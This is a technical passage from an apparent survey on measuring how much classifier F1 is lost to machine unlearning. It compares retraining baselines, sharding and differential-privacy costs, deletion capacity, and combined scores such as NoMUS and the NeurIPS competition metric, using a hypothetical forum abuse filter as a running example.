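The third step is an empirical claim with limited evidence. Guo and Cao report F1 for the retrained and unlearned models but not for the original, so their results cannot show how much the original and retrained models differed, or how misleading the before–after change would have been in their experiments.

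The conclusion still holds, and it does not really depend on bias. A large enough random deletion can also lower the retrained model's F1, and blaming the method for that loss would be just as wrong. The argument relies mainly on its fourth step, that the method's error is its distance from the retrained model because that model is its target. Bias matters because it can make the removal effect large, which makes ignoring that effect a bigger mistake.

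### What Guo and Cao measured

Biased deletion also causes trouble inside the method. The certified methods that Guo and Cao study estimate where retraining would have moved the parameters, using the slope and curvature of the training loss at the original model (a Newton step). They then work out an upper bound Δ on the distance between this estimate and the retrained parameters, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation at least

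σ = Δ√(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε.

The noise added to the unlearned model is proportional to the bound. After a biased deletion, the retrained parameters lie further from the original ones, so the estimate is less reliable and the bound grows. The unlearned model then receives more noise and classifies worse. To counter this, Guo and Cao replace the single long step with several short ones, each confined to a "trust region" where the approximation is still good. This should give a closer estimate, a tighter bound and less noise.

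They tested this on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), which both have ten classes. They biased the forget set by making images from selected classes, such as 0 and 7, much more likely to be deleted. They measured the resulting shift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, and set it to 0.104. Deleting 8,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, half from each of two classes, would shrink each of those classes from 10% of the data to 2.4%, a divergence of about 0.10. Deleting up to 10,000 images at random gave a divergence below 0.00002.

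The score is micro F1 on the test set, which equals accuracy here. The earlier methods are by Chuan Guo and colleagues (2020) and Zhang and colleagues (2024).

| Data set | Method | Retrained F1 | Unlearned F1 | Gap to retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Guo and colleagues, 2020 | 96.29 | 92.35 | 3.94 |
| MNIST | Zhang and colleagues, 2024 | 96.77 | 92.59 | 4.18 |
| MNIST | Trust region | 96.02 | 94.65 | 1.37 |
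| CIFAR-10 | Zhang and colleagues, 2024 | 78.43 | 69.15 | 9.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | Trust region | 76.79 | 73.64 | 3.15 |

On CIFAR-10, the gap between the retrained and unlearned models shrinks from 9.28 points to 3.15 with the new method, an advantage of 6.13 points. But the two methods have different retrained models, which score 78.43 and 76.79. The unlearned models score 69.15 and 73.64, a difference of only 4.49 points. The remaining 1.64 points of the advantage arise because the new method's retrained model scores lower. On MNIST, a lower-scoring retrained model also accounts for 0.75 of the new method's 2.81-point advantage over the method of Zhang and colleagues.

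Guo and Cao acknowledge that the retrained models differ and that this may explain part of the result. They describe the older method's gap as roughly three times the new one's. If both methods were compared with the stronger retrained model, the gaps would be 9.28 points for the older method and 4.79 for the new one, a ratio of about 1.9. With the weaker retrained model, they would be 7.64 and 3.15, a ratio of about 2.4. The new method's gap is still clearly smaller in both cases. It was also smaller on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, at 4.09 points compared with 11.20. However, the new method took about 158 seconds on CIFAR-10, compared with 48 for the older one.

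Guo and Cao also checked whether the number of deletions, rather than their bias, could explain the losses. They deleted up to 10,000 CIFAR-10 images at random and report that the gap varied by less than 0.00001%. With 10,000 test images, one prediction changes the score by 0.01 points, so this would mean no variation at all, which is hard to take literally. Their stronger evidence for the role of bias is that the older method's gap grew as they made the deletions more biased.

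### What the operator needs to know

Comparing only with the retrained model can miss a loss that matters to the forum's users, who experience the change from the original model to the unlearned one. Suppose F1 is 0.80 for the original model and 0.70 for both the retrained and unlearned ones. The gap to retraining is zero, so by that measure the unlearning method has no utility cost, but the forum now has a much worse abuse filter. An operator deciding whether to deploy the unlearned model cares about the whole loss of 0.10, whatever its cause.

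The objection is right about deployment, but it does not rescue the before–after change as a measure of methods. The comparisons answer different questions:

| Comparison | Question |
|---|---|
| Before–after change | How much worse is the new classifier than the one in use now? |
| Removal effect | What would losing these data cost even if unlearning were perfect? |
| Gap to retraining | How much F1 would the operator gain by retraining instead? |

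If the law requires deletion, the operator cannot keep the original model, however large the before–after change. A large change may still be a reason to hire more moderators or collect new posts. The removal effect indicates how much of the loss new data would have to offset. The gap to retraining helps the operator decide whether a full training run is worth the cost. In the example it is not, because retraining would also give 0.70.

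In a voluntary clean-up, by contrast, the operator can keep the original model if the new one is worse, so the change in F1 after removal is directly relevant to the choice. But an operator who looks only at that change may settle for the unlearned model too early. In the invented case of bad labels, a rise from 0.80 to 0.82 would justify deploying the unlearned model, but a gap of 0.04 between it and a retrained model would be a reason to retrain first.

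The before–after change is much more practical to measure because the operator already has both models. The other two comparisons require a retrained model, and unlearning is supposed to avoid retraining. This is probably why the before–after comparison persists.

### Why retraining itself can lower F1

The removal effect is often positive because models learn better from more data. According to *Machine Unlearning*, even full retraining may lose accuracy if the deletions make up too large a fraction of the data or include prototypical examples, which represent their class especially well. Less obviously, accuracy may also fall if the deletions include examples so unusual that the model had to memorise them.

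*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) offers a theory of why this happens. In this theory, each class is a mixture of subpopulations. Abusive posts, for instance, might include common insults, threats, and slurs known only in one region. A few subpopulations are common and very many are rare, so a training set will contain many that appear exactly once. A single example is not enough to determine whether its subpopulation will appear again. Some will, and the algorithm can only classify those correctly by memorising the label of the one example it has. An algorithm that does not memorise one-off examples therefore loses accuracy across the rare subpopulations as a whole.

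Feldman's definition of memorisation is itself a comparison between an original and a retrained model. For training example i, with input x and label y, it is

mem(i) = Pr[model trained on all the data predicts y for x] − Pr[model trained without example i predicts y for x].

This score is a removal effect, measured by accuracy on the deleted example instead of F1 on the test set. If the original model labels a rare slur as abusive 95% of the time and the retrained model does so 15% of the time, the score is 0.80. Feldman suggests treating a label as memorised when the score is above a fixed level, such as 0.5.

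Feldman illustrates how much the tail can matter with 50,000 training examples from 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are the only one from their subpopulation. With ten equally common classes, the lowest achievable error rate is about 15%, and a model that does not fit these single examples has an error rate about seven points higher. Each single example that a model gets wrong adds at least 0.47/50,000 to its expected error. If an operator deleted 1,000 of them and the retrained model guessed a tenth of their labels correctly, the error rate would rise by at least 0.8 points. Deleting 1,000 examples from common subpopulations would barely change the error rate, provided that others from each subpopulation remained.

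The theory has some experimental support. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) found that neural networks memorise training examples that significantly improve accuracy on visually similar test examples. These pairs of training and test examples were visually atypical, and most examples belonged to only one pair. Deleting such a training image would therefore tend to lower accuracy on one particular test image. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), cautions that it is unclear how far the theoretical results extend to more typical data sets, and that memorising wrong labels can hurt when there are many of them. Feldman makes a related exception for a mislabelled example of a well-represented type. The model can learn the right label from the other examples, and memorising the wrong one can do harm, so deleting the mislabelled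 example should raise F1.

These results all concern accuracy, but the same mechanism applies to F1. The effect is probably larger when the rare types belong to a rare class, because each lost true positive then lowers the score more. But the effect of a single deletion will almost never be visible in the test score. If a type of abuse makes up one post in 100,000, a test set of 1,000 posts will usually contain no example of it, so the measured removal effect will be zero even if the retrained model can no longer detect that type at all.

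### Costs paid before any deletion

Some methods make later deletions easy by changing how the original model is trained. Part of the loss in utility then occurs before anyone requests a deletion, so comparing the model before and after removal cannot detect it.

SISA, which trains separate models on separate shards of the data, is the clearest example. Suppose a single model trained on all the forum's posts has an F1 of 0.80, but the operator expects many deletion requests and so uses SISA with 20 shards. If 5,000 of the training posts are abusive, each of the 20 models learns from only about 250 of them, and their combined F1 might be 0.74. After the operator deletes the 2,000 posts and retrains the affected models, it might be 0.73, a before–after change of 0.01. Because SISA is exact, the gap to retraining is zero on average if the reference is the same sharded system trained from scratch.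 Neither comparison includes the 0.06 of F1 that the forum lost from the first day by using SISA rather than a single model, and would have lost even if no user had ever left.

The remedy is to add the single model to the comparison:

F1(single original) − F1(sharded, after deletion) = [F1(single original) − F1(sharded original)] + [F1(sharded original) − F1(sharded, after deletion)]

The first bracket on the right is the cost paid in advance, 0.06 in this example.

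*Machine Unlearning* measured the loss of utility as the difference in accuracy between SISA and a single model. With 20 shards, accuracy on two simple tasks, SVHN and a set of shopping records, fell by less than two points. Beyond 20 shards, the loss on simple tasks exceeded five points. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, a single model was 76.15% accurate, and sharding lowered accuracy by 18.76 points on average. Averaging the models' probabilities instead of counting their votes recovered only 1.68 of those points.

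The researchers attribute the damage to the small number of examples per class in each shard. ImageNet has about 1,280 training images per class, so splitting it into 20 shards would leave about 64 per class in each. Starting from a model already trained on other data reduces the damage considerably. When they started with an ImageNet model and split a different set of 100 classes into ten shards, the loss was about four points. These figures would be the same in micro F1, so they do not show the effect on rare classes, which have the fewest examples to split.

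For graph neural networks, Dong and colleagues report how much sharding lowers F1, although their scores are probably also accuracies. They compared three versions of GraphEraser, which applies sharding to graphs, with an ordinary retrained model. On Cora, with one type of network, the retrained model scored 76.88 and the three versions scored between 43.79 and 50.68. Splitting a citation network can separate a paper from the papers it cites, so a shard may lose information as well as examples. The drop ranged from 33 points in this comparison to 0.15 on a network of computer scientists with a different model. Because the retrained model was a single model without shards, the reported gaps include the performance lost to sharding before any data was removed.

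Differential privacy adds noise during training so that no single example can influence the model much. If the guarantee is strong enough to cover all the deleted examples together, the operator can respond to a deletion request by leaving the model as it is. Allouah, Kazdan and colleagues (2024), in *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning*, call this "lazy" differential privacy and note that it satisfies the definition of approximate unlearning. The before–after change is then truly zero, but private training has already reduced the model's utility. Feldman cites experiments in which it lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on MNIST and from 92.8% to 82.7% on SVHN.

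### Deletion capacity

Theorists avoid the problem of hidden costs by choosing another reference: the best model that could exist. Let L(w) be the average loss on new examples of a model with parameters w, and let L* be the lowest value that any parameters can achieve. The *excess risk* of a model is its expected loss minus L*. For an unlearned model it has three parts:

L(unlearned) − L* = [L(original) − L*] + [L(retrained) − L(original)] + [L(unlearned) − L(retrained)]

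The first bracket is the original model's shortfall, including any caused by sharding or private training. The last two are the removal effect and the gap to retraining, measured in loss.

Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021), in *Remember What You Want to Forget*, use excess risk to define the *deletion capacity* of an unlearning method. This is the largest number m of training examples that the method can remove while satisfying

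E[max over forget sets U of at most m examples: L(unlearned) − L*] ≤ 0.01.

Taking the maximum amounts to letting an adversary pick the forget set, so the definition covers the most damaging requests, not just typical ones. *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (Huang and Canonne, 2023) replaces 0.01 with an arbitrary threshold α.

A threshold of 0.01 may still allow a large drop in F1. If the loss is the error rate, 0.01 corresponds to ten errors in 1,000 posts, and ten extra misses lowered the forum's F1 from 0.80 to 0.67. An operator who wanted to protect the F1 of a rare class would need a much smaller α.

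Sekhari and colleagues use a simple learning problem to show why capacity is limited even when unlearning is exact. The training data are fair coin flips, recorded as 0 or 1. The model is a single number w, and its loss on a flip z is (w − z)². The best value is 0.5, and the excess risk of any other w is (w − 0.5)². Training sets w to the average of the flips. To delete some flips, the operator can subtract them from the total and divide by the new count, which gives the same w as retraining.

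Suppose there are 1,000 flips, 500 of them ones, and every deletion request is for a one. After 100 deletions, w is 400/900, or 0.444, and the excess risk is 0.003. After 167 deletions, w drops just below 0.40 and the excess risk passes 0.01. The gap to retraining is zero throughout, so the whole loss is a removal effect. Sekhari and colleagues prove more generally that, for some learning problems, no method can delete more than a certain fraction of the data and keep the excess risk within the threshold, even with access to all the retained examples.

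Below that ceiling, the number of examples a method can delete depends on the information it uses. Sekhari and colleagues show that for convex losses, which have no suboptimal local minima where training could get stuck, methods based on differential privacy alone can delete on the order of n/√d examples, where n is the number of training examples and d is the number of parameters. Their own method can delete at least on the order of n/d^(1/4). With 100,000 examples and 10,000 parameters, and ignoring constants, the differential privacy methods can delete 1,000 examples and theirs can delete 10,000.

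The improvement comes from using the deleted examples and a stored summary of the training loss's curvature. With these, the method can estimate the retrained parameters closely enough that the noise it needs grows with (m/n)² rather than m/n. However, Huang and Canonne point out that storing information about the training data risks leaking it. They also prove that, without such information, the number of possible deletions for convex losses is proportional to the permitted excess risk α.

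Allouah and colleagues later removed the dependence on d, the number of parameters. Their method can delete a constant fraction of the data if the forget set comes from the same distribution as the test data and the training loss has a single lowest point. The result fails for forget sets unlike the rest of the data, such as corrupted examples, and removing even one such example can take longer than retraining. For these cases they propose a different training procedure that limits the influence of outliers. Deep neural networks generally satisfy neither the convexity nor the single-lowest-point assumption, so none of these capacities can be used to forecast that of the forum's classifier.

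Allouah and colleagues also define a *computational deletion capacity*, the number of examples that a method can remove within a given time. The time limit is needed because retraining from scratch would otherwise allow the most deletions at a fixed loss. The comparison also needs a limit on loss, since a model that ignores its training data never needs updating and would otherwise rank first.

*Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) studies methods that receive only the trained model and the examples to forget. It shows that different data sets can produce the same trained model but require very different models after the same deletion. For example, the numbers 1, 5, 6 and the numbers 4, 5, 6 both have a median of 5, but after the 6 is deleted, the medians are 3 and 4.5. A method that receives only the median of 5 and the deleted 6 cannot determine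 which new median is right. Some of the gap to retraining may therefore be due to information that the operator did not keep, and no improvement in the method would close that part of the gap.

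## Differences, ratios and combined scores

Every comparison so far has been a difference between two F1 scores. Researchers also divide one score by the other, take the absolute value of the difference, or combine it with a measure of forgetting. These choices can change which unlearning method looks best, even when every model's predictions stay the same.

### Ways to compare two scores

Let A be the F1 of the reference model, which may be the original or the retrained model, and let U be the F1 of the unlearned model. The table applies the common scales to two drops in F1 of the same size.

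| Scale | Formula | 0.95 to 0.90 | 0.55 to 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed difference | A − U | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Absolute difference | A − U without its sign | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Ratio | U / A | 0.947 | 0.909 |
| Growth in shortfall | (A − U) / (1 − A) | 100% | 11% |

The second fall is worse when measured by the ratio, because 0.05 is a larger share of 0.55 than of 0.95. The first is much worse when measured by the last row, because the *shortfall*, the distance from a perfect score of 1, doubles from 0.05 to 0.10. In the second case it grows only from 0.45 to 0.50.

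The signed difference is the best default. It has the same units as the scores, and an operator can compare it directly with a limit such as 0.02. The removal effect and the gap to retraining also add up to the before–after change, whereas ratios have to be multiplied:

F1(unlearned) / F1(original) = [F1(retrained) / F1(original)] × [F1(unlearned) / F1(retrained)]

If the F1 score is 0.90 for the original model, 0.86 for the retrained model and 0.85 for the unlearned model, the unlearned model keeps 0.85/0.90 = 0.944 of the original score. This ratio is the product of the retrained-to-original ratio, 0.86/0.90 = 0.956, and the unlearned-to-retrained ratio, 0.85/0.86 = 0.988.

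A ratio shows what share of its performance a classifier kept, which is useful, for example, when averaging results over tasks with very different starting scores. It is only informative if a useless classifier scores close to zero. On a test set where half the posts are abusive, flagging every post gives an F1 of 0.67. A model that scored 0.80 before unlearning and flags every post afterwards would keep 83% of its F1, even though it can no longer tell abusive posts from the rest.

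Growth in shortfall suits a strong classifier when each mistake uses up something, such as a moderator's time. For accuracy, the shortfall is the error rate, so growth of 50% means 50% more mistakes. For F1, growth in shortfall only roughly matches growth in mistakes. Ten extra misses raise the forum's mistakes by 50%, from 20 to 30, but raise the shortfall by 67%, from 0.20 to 0.33. The measure also becomes erratic near a perfect score, where a fall from 0.999 to 0.997 counts as growth of 200%.

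### The reference behind a ratio

A ratio to the original model and a ratio to the retrained model can lead to opposite conclusions. Safa, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparative Study of Machine Unlearning Techniques*, divide each model's accuracy by the original's and treat values close to 100% as ideal. In one experiment they removed the class "rocket" from two image classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One method they tried, selective synaptic dampening, shrinks the parameters that matter most to the forget set. The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it.

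| Classifier | Retrained / original | Dampened / original | Dampened / retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 105.10% | 98.94% | 94.1% |
| ResNet-18 | 94.06% | 98.61% | 104.8% |

Dampening lost a little over 1% of test accuracy on each classifier compared with the original model. Compared with retraining, it was about 6% worse on the first classifier and 5% better on the second. Safa and colleagues explain that the original vision transformer was still improving when its training stopped, so further training of almost any kind helped. Another method, which fine-tunes the model on deliberately wrong labels for the forget set, reached 107.96% of the original's accuracy. A method can therefore score above 100%, and one that scores 100% may still have room to improve.

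Some ratios use different data in the numerator and denominator. *Machine Unlearning Through Fine-Grained Model Parameters Perturbation* (Zuo, Tang and colleagues, 2024) defines a "memory retention rate" that, as written, divides the unlearned model's accuracy on the retain set by the original model's accuracy on the forget set. If a model scored 0.95 on the retain set and 0.90 on the forget set, leaving it unchanged would give a retention rate of 106%. The mismatch could be larger with F1, because the positive class may be more common in one set than in the other.

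*Targeted Unlearning Using Perturbed Sign Gradient Methods With Applications On Medical Images* (2025) divides accuracy on held-out data of the kind to be forgotten by accuracy on held-out data of the kind to be kept, and counts a lower ratio as better. A model with accuracies of 10% and 80% gets 0.125, and so does a model with 5% and 40%, although the second is only half as accurate on the kind of data to be kept.

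### What the absolute value discards

Taking the absolute difference in F1 between the unlearned and retrained models makes sense for measuring how closely a method imitates retraining, since a score that is too high can be a sign of incomplete forgetting. It makes much less sense for measuring lost utility, because a model that scores two points above the retrained one gets the same figure as a model that scores two points below it, even though only the lower-scoring model has lost any utility.

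Khalil, Setayesh and Li (2025) report both kinds of gap in *CoUn*. They removed a random 10% of CIFAR-100's training images from a ResNet-18 classifier and compared six unlearning methods, four of which are in the table. Fine-tuning continues training on the retain set. NegGrad+ also pushes up the error on the forget set, and ℓ1-sparse adds a penalty that drives parameters towards zero. CoUn, their own method, fine-tunes while rearranging the model's internal representations of the retained images. The table gives each method's gap from retraining in percentage points, averaged over ten runs. Gaps in the test column are signed, and a positive number is a loss.

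| Method | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | Test accuracy | Membership inference | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 7.87 | 0.01 | −1.19 | 4.38 | 3.36 |
| NegGrad+ | 5.83 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 1.67 |
| ℓ1-sparse | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 5.63 | 1.65 |
| CoUn | 2.25 | 0.01 | 2.68 | 0.62 | 1.39 |

The fine-tuned model was 1.19 points more accurate on new images than the retrained model, and this difference enters the average in the last column as an error of 1.19.

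Averaging absolute differences can also make random variation look like a loss. Suppose the unlearned model scores 0.02 above the retrained one in one run and 0.02 below it in the next. The mean signed difference is zero, but the mean absolute difference is 0.02. An analyst who wants an absolute gap should average the signed differences first and then drop the sign. The gaps in the table are calculated this way.

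### The average gap

The last column is the most common combined score in this literature. *AMUN* (2025) describes it as the metric that recent papers use to compare methods. With each gap measured against the retrained model, the usual version is

Average gap = (|forget gap| + |retain gap| + |test gap| + |membership inference gap|) / 4.

Gaps of (8, 0, 0, 0), (2, 2, 2, 2) and (0, 0, 8, 0) all average 2. In the third case, the method matches retraining perfectly except for an eight-point difference on new examples. If that difference were a loss, an operator worried about utility would reject the model, but might accept one with gaps of (8, 0, 0, 0).

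CoUn has the best average gap in the table, but its test accuracy is 2.68 points below the retrained model's. That is about 268 more mistakes on CIFAR-100's 10,000 test images. ℓ1-sparse ranks behind CoUn but makes about 61 more mistakes than the retrained model. Retain accuracy is nearly the same for all four methods, so a quarter of the average has almost no effect on how they compare.

The ranking also depends on which gaps are averaged. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports the four-part average and a second one that uses only test accuracy and membership inference. With the figures above, the two-part average would rank NegGrad+ first of the four methods at 0.41 and CoUn second at 1.65. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) averages one set of gaps for random deletions and another for the removal of whole classes. Average gaps from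 different papers are therefore rarely comparable, even when the papers use the same membership inference attack.

The gap in forget accuracy, one of the usual components of a combined score, is also weak evidence of forgetting. In their analysis of the NeurIPS competition, Triantafillou and colleagues found that several methods with similar gaps differed greatly on a much more thorough measure of forgetting. A method can match the retrained model's accuracy on the forget set as a whole while treating individual examples quite differently.

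Replacing accuracy with F1 changes the weights in the average gap, even if no one intends it to. The forum's ten extra misses lower accuracy by 1 point, which adds 0.25 to the average gap. The same misses lower F1 on the abusive class by 13 points, which adds 3.3 and would probably outweigh everything else. The operator may want this, but it should be a deliberate choice.

Percentage changes in an average gap need particular care. Khalil and colleagues report that CoUn outperformed the best earlier method by 16.7% on CIFAR-10, where the average gap fell from 0.30 to 0.25 percentage points. On test accuracy alone, the earlier method was slightly closer to retraining.

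### The NeurIPS competition score

The organisers of the 2023 NeurIPS competition multiplied instead of averaging:

Final score = F × [retain accuracy(unlearned) / retain accuracy(retrained)] × [test accuracy(unlearned) / test accuracy(retrained)]

Here F is forgetting quality. To measure it, the organisers ran each entry 512 times and compared the resulting models with 512 retrained ones. For each forgotten photograph, they looked for the simple threshold rule that best separated the outputs of the two groups. They used the rule's error rates to estimate ε, the parameter in the definition of approximate unlearning. Each photograph receives points, which halve with each further 0.5 of ε, and F is the average number of points per photograph.

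Multiplying the terms prevents a method from scoring well on forgetting or accuracy alone. The final score is close to zero if the method forgets nothing, because F is close to zero, and the accuracy ratios lower the score if the method ruins the classifier. The entry with the best forgetting quality reset 99% of the weights in most of the network's layers before training it further, and the accuracy ratios lowered its score more than any other leading entry's.

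Triantafillou and colleagues describe the ratios as a penalty for being less accurate than the retrained model. But the formula as printed has no cap, so a ratio above 1 raises the score. An unlearned model that is 5% more accurate than the retrained one on the retain set and 5% less accurate on the test set has a combined factor of 1.05 × 0.95, or 0.9975. The gain on the retain set, which may only reflect better memory of old photographs, almost cancels the loss on new ones. Capping each ratio at 1 would give a factor of 0.95.

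This could not have mattered much in the competition. The original model's test accuracy was 96.43%, so if the retrained models were about as accurate, no test ratio could exceed roughly 1.04. The effect could be larger in an F1 version. With a retrained F1 of 0.60, the ratio could reach 1.67.

F1 may still be worth using here because one of the competition's ten age groups was far more common than the others, and the forget set came from only two groups. A ratio of macro F1 scores would be more sensitive than accuracy to damage in the rare groups.

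### NoMUS

The normalised machine unlearning score, or NoMUS, is a weighted sum. Choi and Na (2023), in *Towards Machine Unlearning Benchmarks*, define it as

NoMUS = λ × test accuracy + (1 − λ) × (1 − 2 × |M − 0.5|),

where M is the accuracy of a membership inference attack on the forgotten examples. An attack no better than guessing earns full marks for forgetting. They set λ to 0.5 and describe this as equal weighting, but a change of one point in M moves the score by a full point, while a change of one point in test accuracy moves it by half a point. A method can therefore lose ten points of accuracy and make up for it by bringing the attack five points closer to chance.

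In MUFAC, one of the two benchmarks, a model has to sort photographs of faces into eight age groups and then forget certain people.

| Model | Test accuracy | Attack's distance from 50% | NoMUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.5% | 21.4 points | 0.584 |
| Fine-tuned on the retain set | 60.6% | 21.3 points | 0.590 |
| Trained in reverse on the forget set | 40.5% | 4.9 points | 0.654 |
| Retrained | 48.8% | 4.5 points | 0.699 |

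Reverse training lowered accuracy by 19 points, but its combined score was still well above the original model's. When the combined score is a sum, better forgetting can offset a loss of utility of any size. If F1 replaced accuracy in NoMUS, a classifier that flagged nothing would have an F1 of zero but would still have a NoMUS of 0.50 if the attack failed against it. Its score under the competition's formula would be zero, because that formula multiplies the components.

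NoMUS also has no term for the retrained model, so a method can score far above the standard it should imitate. Jung, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Attack and Reset for Unlearning*, repeated the MUFAC benchmark with ten seeds. Their own method, which resets half of the network's filters and then fine-tunes, averaged a NoMUS of 0.790, compared with 0.642 for retraining. Its test accuracy was 59.3%, compared with 40.3% for the retrained model. Part of that difference may be due to training time, since every method ran for ten epochs and retraining started from scratch. Readers would ask about this if they saw a signed accuracy gap to retraining of −19 points, whereas a NoMUS of 0.790 looks like a good result.

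On the other benchmark, MUCAC, Choi and Na report a score of 0.886 for the original model and 0.863 for the retrained one. The original model's higher score may be due to chance in a single training run, because the ten retrained models of Jung and colleagues averaged 0.908. But the formula can produce this order whenever the attack is weak. If an attack can barely identify the original model's training examples, forgetting them can raise the score only slightly, and the more accurate model scores higher.

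### Oracle-gap recovery

When the point of unlearning is to remove harmful data, the natural question is how much of the possible improvement the method achieved. Vedernikov, whose study removed people with unreliable labels from a model that rates engagement in videos, measures this with *oracle-gap recovery*. The "oracle" is the retrained model, and the formula is

Recovery = [score(unlearned) − score(original)] / [score(retrained) − score(original)].

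A value of 0% means no improvement, and 100% means as much improvement as retraining gives. The measure is defined only when the retrained model beats the original.

EngageNet has clips of 127 people and DAiSEE has clips of 112. In both datasets, nobody in the evaluation clips appears in the training data. With three people removed, the unlearning method recovered 89.3% of the gain in accuracy on EngageNet and 92.5% on DAiSEE. It took about a quarter of the computing time needed to train the original model, whereas retraining took nearly as long as the original training. Brief extra training on the retained clips took slightly less computing time than unlearning but recovered only 36.7% of the gain on EngageNet and 23.3% on DAiSEE.

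These percentages summarise the comparison well, but they are based on few clips. The reported accuracies correspond to the following counts out of EngageNet's 1,071 evaluation clips.

| People removed | Extra clips correct after retraining | Extra clips correct after unlearning | Reported recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 9 | 82.4% |
| 3 | 19 | 17 | 89.3% |
| 5 | 16 | 13 | 81.2% |

The unlearned model fell short of retraining by two, two and three clips across the three rows. Recovery seems to peak in the middle row, where three people are removed, and Vedernikov calls this the strongest setting. The percentage is highest there mainly because retraining gained most in that row. One clip more or less would change recovery by five to nine percentage points, and the study reports one result per model, with no measure of spread over repeated runs.

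The measure fails when the original and retrained models have nearly the same score. Suppose they score 0.800 and 0.804, and the unlearned model scores 0.796. Recovery is −0.004/0.004, or −100%, which looks like a severe loss. If the unlearned model had scored 0.808 instead, recovery would be 200%. The gap to retraining is small in both cases, at 0.008 in the first and −0.004 in the second. On a test set the size of the forum's, all of these differences are smaller than the effect of one extra miss.

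The requirement that retraining improve the score also rules out most privacy deletions, for which the formula can be misleading. If the original model scores 0.90, the retrained one 0.86 and the unlearned one 0.80, the formula gives −0.10/−0.04, or 250%, and a lower unlearned score would make this "recovery" even higher. The measure is best kept for clean-ups in which retraining brings a gain much larger than the noise, and even then the three scores should appear beside it.

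### One number or several

Some tasks need a single number. A competition with more than a thousand teams has to rank them, and automatic tuning needs a value to optimize. When Triantafillou and colleagues compared the winning entries with existing methods, they tuned the existing methods by trying several settings and keeping the one with the highest final score. Fixing a formula in advance also prevents researchers from deciding afterwards that the metric on which they did best is the one that matters.

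Any such formula gives utility a weight relative to forgetting, and nobody has established what that weight should be. Triantafillou and colleagues review several proposals besides their own and conclude that it is not clear in advance when one is preferable to another. They also acknowledge that the competition entries had an advantage under the competition's score, because their developers had worked to improve it.

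A study of utility cost has a much stronger reason to report separate figures, because readers can compute any combined score from the F1 scores and the forgetting results but can't calculate the loss of F1 from a NoMUS of 0.65. *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) names the absolute gap in forget accuracy as its primary measure and reports retain accuracy, test accuracy and membership inference separately. *When unlearning is free* (Kleiman, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) uses the competition's score but also reports running time, attack accuracy, and accuracy on the forget and retain sets.

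An operator can choose one method without a combined score by setting a requirement for forgetting and ranking the methods that meet it by their loss of F1. The competition treated speed this way, setting a time limit instead of adding a term to the formula. In the CIFAR-100 comparison, if the operator accepts only methods within one point of retraining on membership inference, NegGrad+ and CoUn pass, and NegGrad+ ranks first because it loses only 0.10 points of test accuracy. If the operator instead requires methods to be within three points of retraining on forget accuracy, ℓ1-sparse and CoUn pass, and ℓ1-sparse ranks first. Only CoUn meets both requirements, and the operator can decide whether that is worth 2.68 points of accuracy.

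## What counts as the retrained baseline

Retraining can produce different models from the same data, but the gap to retraining has so far used the F1 score of only one. Suppose the forum's operator retrains five times on the same 98,000 posts, with different random starting values each time, and gets F1 scores of 0.75, 0.76, 0.77, 0.78 and 0.79. If the unlearned model scores 0.76, its gap ranges from −0.01 to 0.03, depending on which retrained model the operator uses.

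### A distribution of models

The retrained model is better understood as a probability distribution over models. Let A be the training procedure, including its randomness, and U the unlearning method. The gap is then a difference between two averages:

Gap to retraining = E[F1(A(D∖S))] − E[F1(U(A(D), S, D))]

The first average is over the random choices in retraining, and the second is over those in training the original model and in unlearning. Lanyon and colleagues found that unlearned models that start from different original models typically vary more than the retrained baseline, so the second average is usually harder to estimate.

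No single set of parameters could serve as the standard. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) shows that two data sets with no example in common can lead to practically identical parameters. The parameters alone therefore cannot show whether a model learned from the forget set, and a definition of unlearning has to refer to the procedure that produced them. Some evaluations compare distributions over many models. For each example, *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) compares the distribution of classification margins across 100 retrained models with the distribution across 100 unlearned models.

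### What belongs to the recipe

The distribution depends on the training recipe. The formal definition of unlearning holds relative to a fixed learning algorithm, so a different recipe gives a different reference. A study that reports a gap should state at least the following:

| Part of the recipe | Why it matters for the retrained F1 |
|---|---|
| Hyperparameters, such as learning rate and class weights | Values tuned on the full data may suit the smaller data set less well |
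| Length of training | After a deletion, equal epochs no longer mean equal steps |
| Batch size | Larger batches mean fewer updates per epoch |
| Initialisation | A pretrained starting point may already reflect the deleted data |
| Stopping rule | Early stopping can end the two training runs at different points |
| Order of training stages | The same data in another order can produce a different model |

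Retraining with "the same recipe" could mean keeping either the number of epochs (passes through the data) or the number of update steps the same. With batches of 100, ten epochs over the forum's 100,000 posts take 10,000 steps. After a deletion of 30,000 posts, ten epochs take only 7,000 steps, so the model trains for less time. An operator who keeps the number of steps at 10,000 instead goes through each remaining post about 14 times.

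The starting weights determine what retraining can remove. *DecisionUnlearn-Bench* (2026) starts the original and retrained models from the same pretrained model, so the retrained one is a reference only for deleting the later, task-specific training data. It may still hold related information from pretraining. If the forum's classifier starts from a language model pretrained on the departed users' posts from the open web, retraining on the retain set will not remove that influence. The removal effect will probably be small too, because much of the classifier's ability comes from pretraining.

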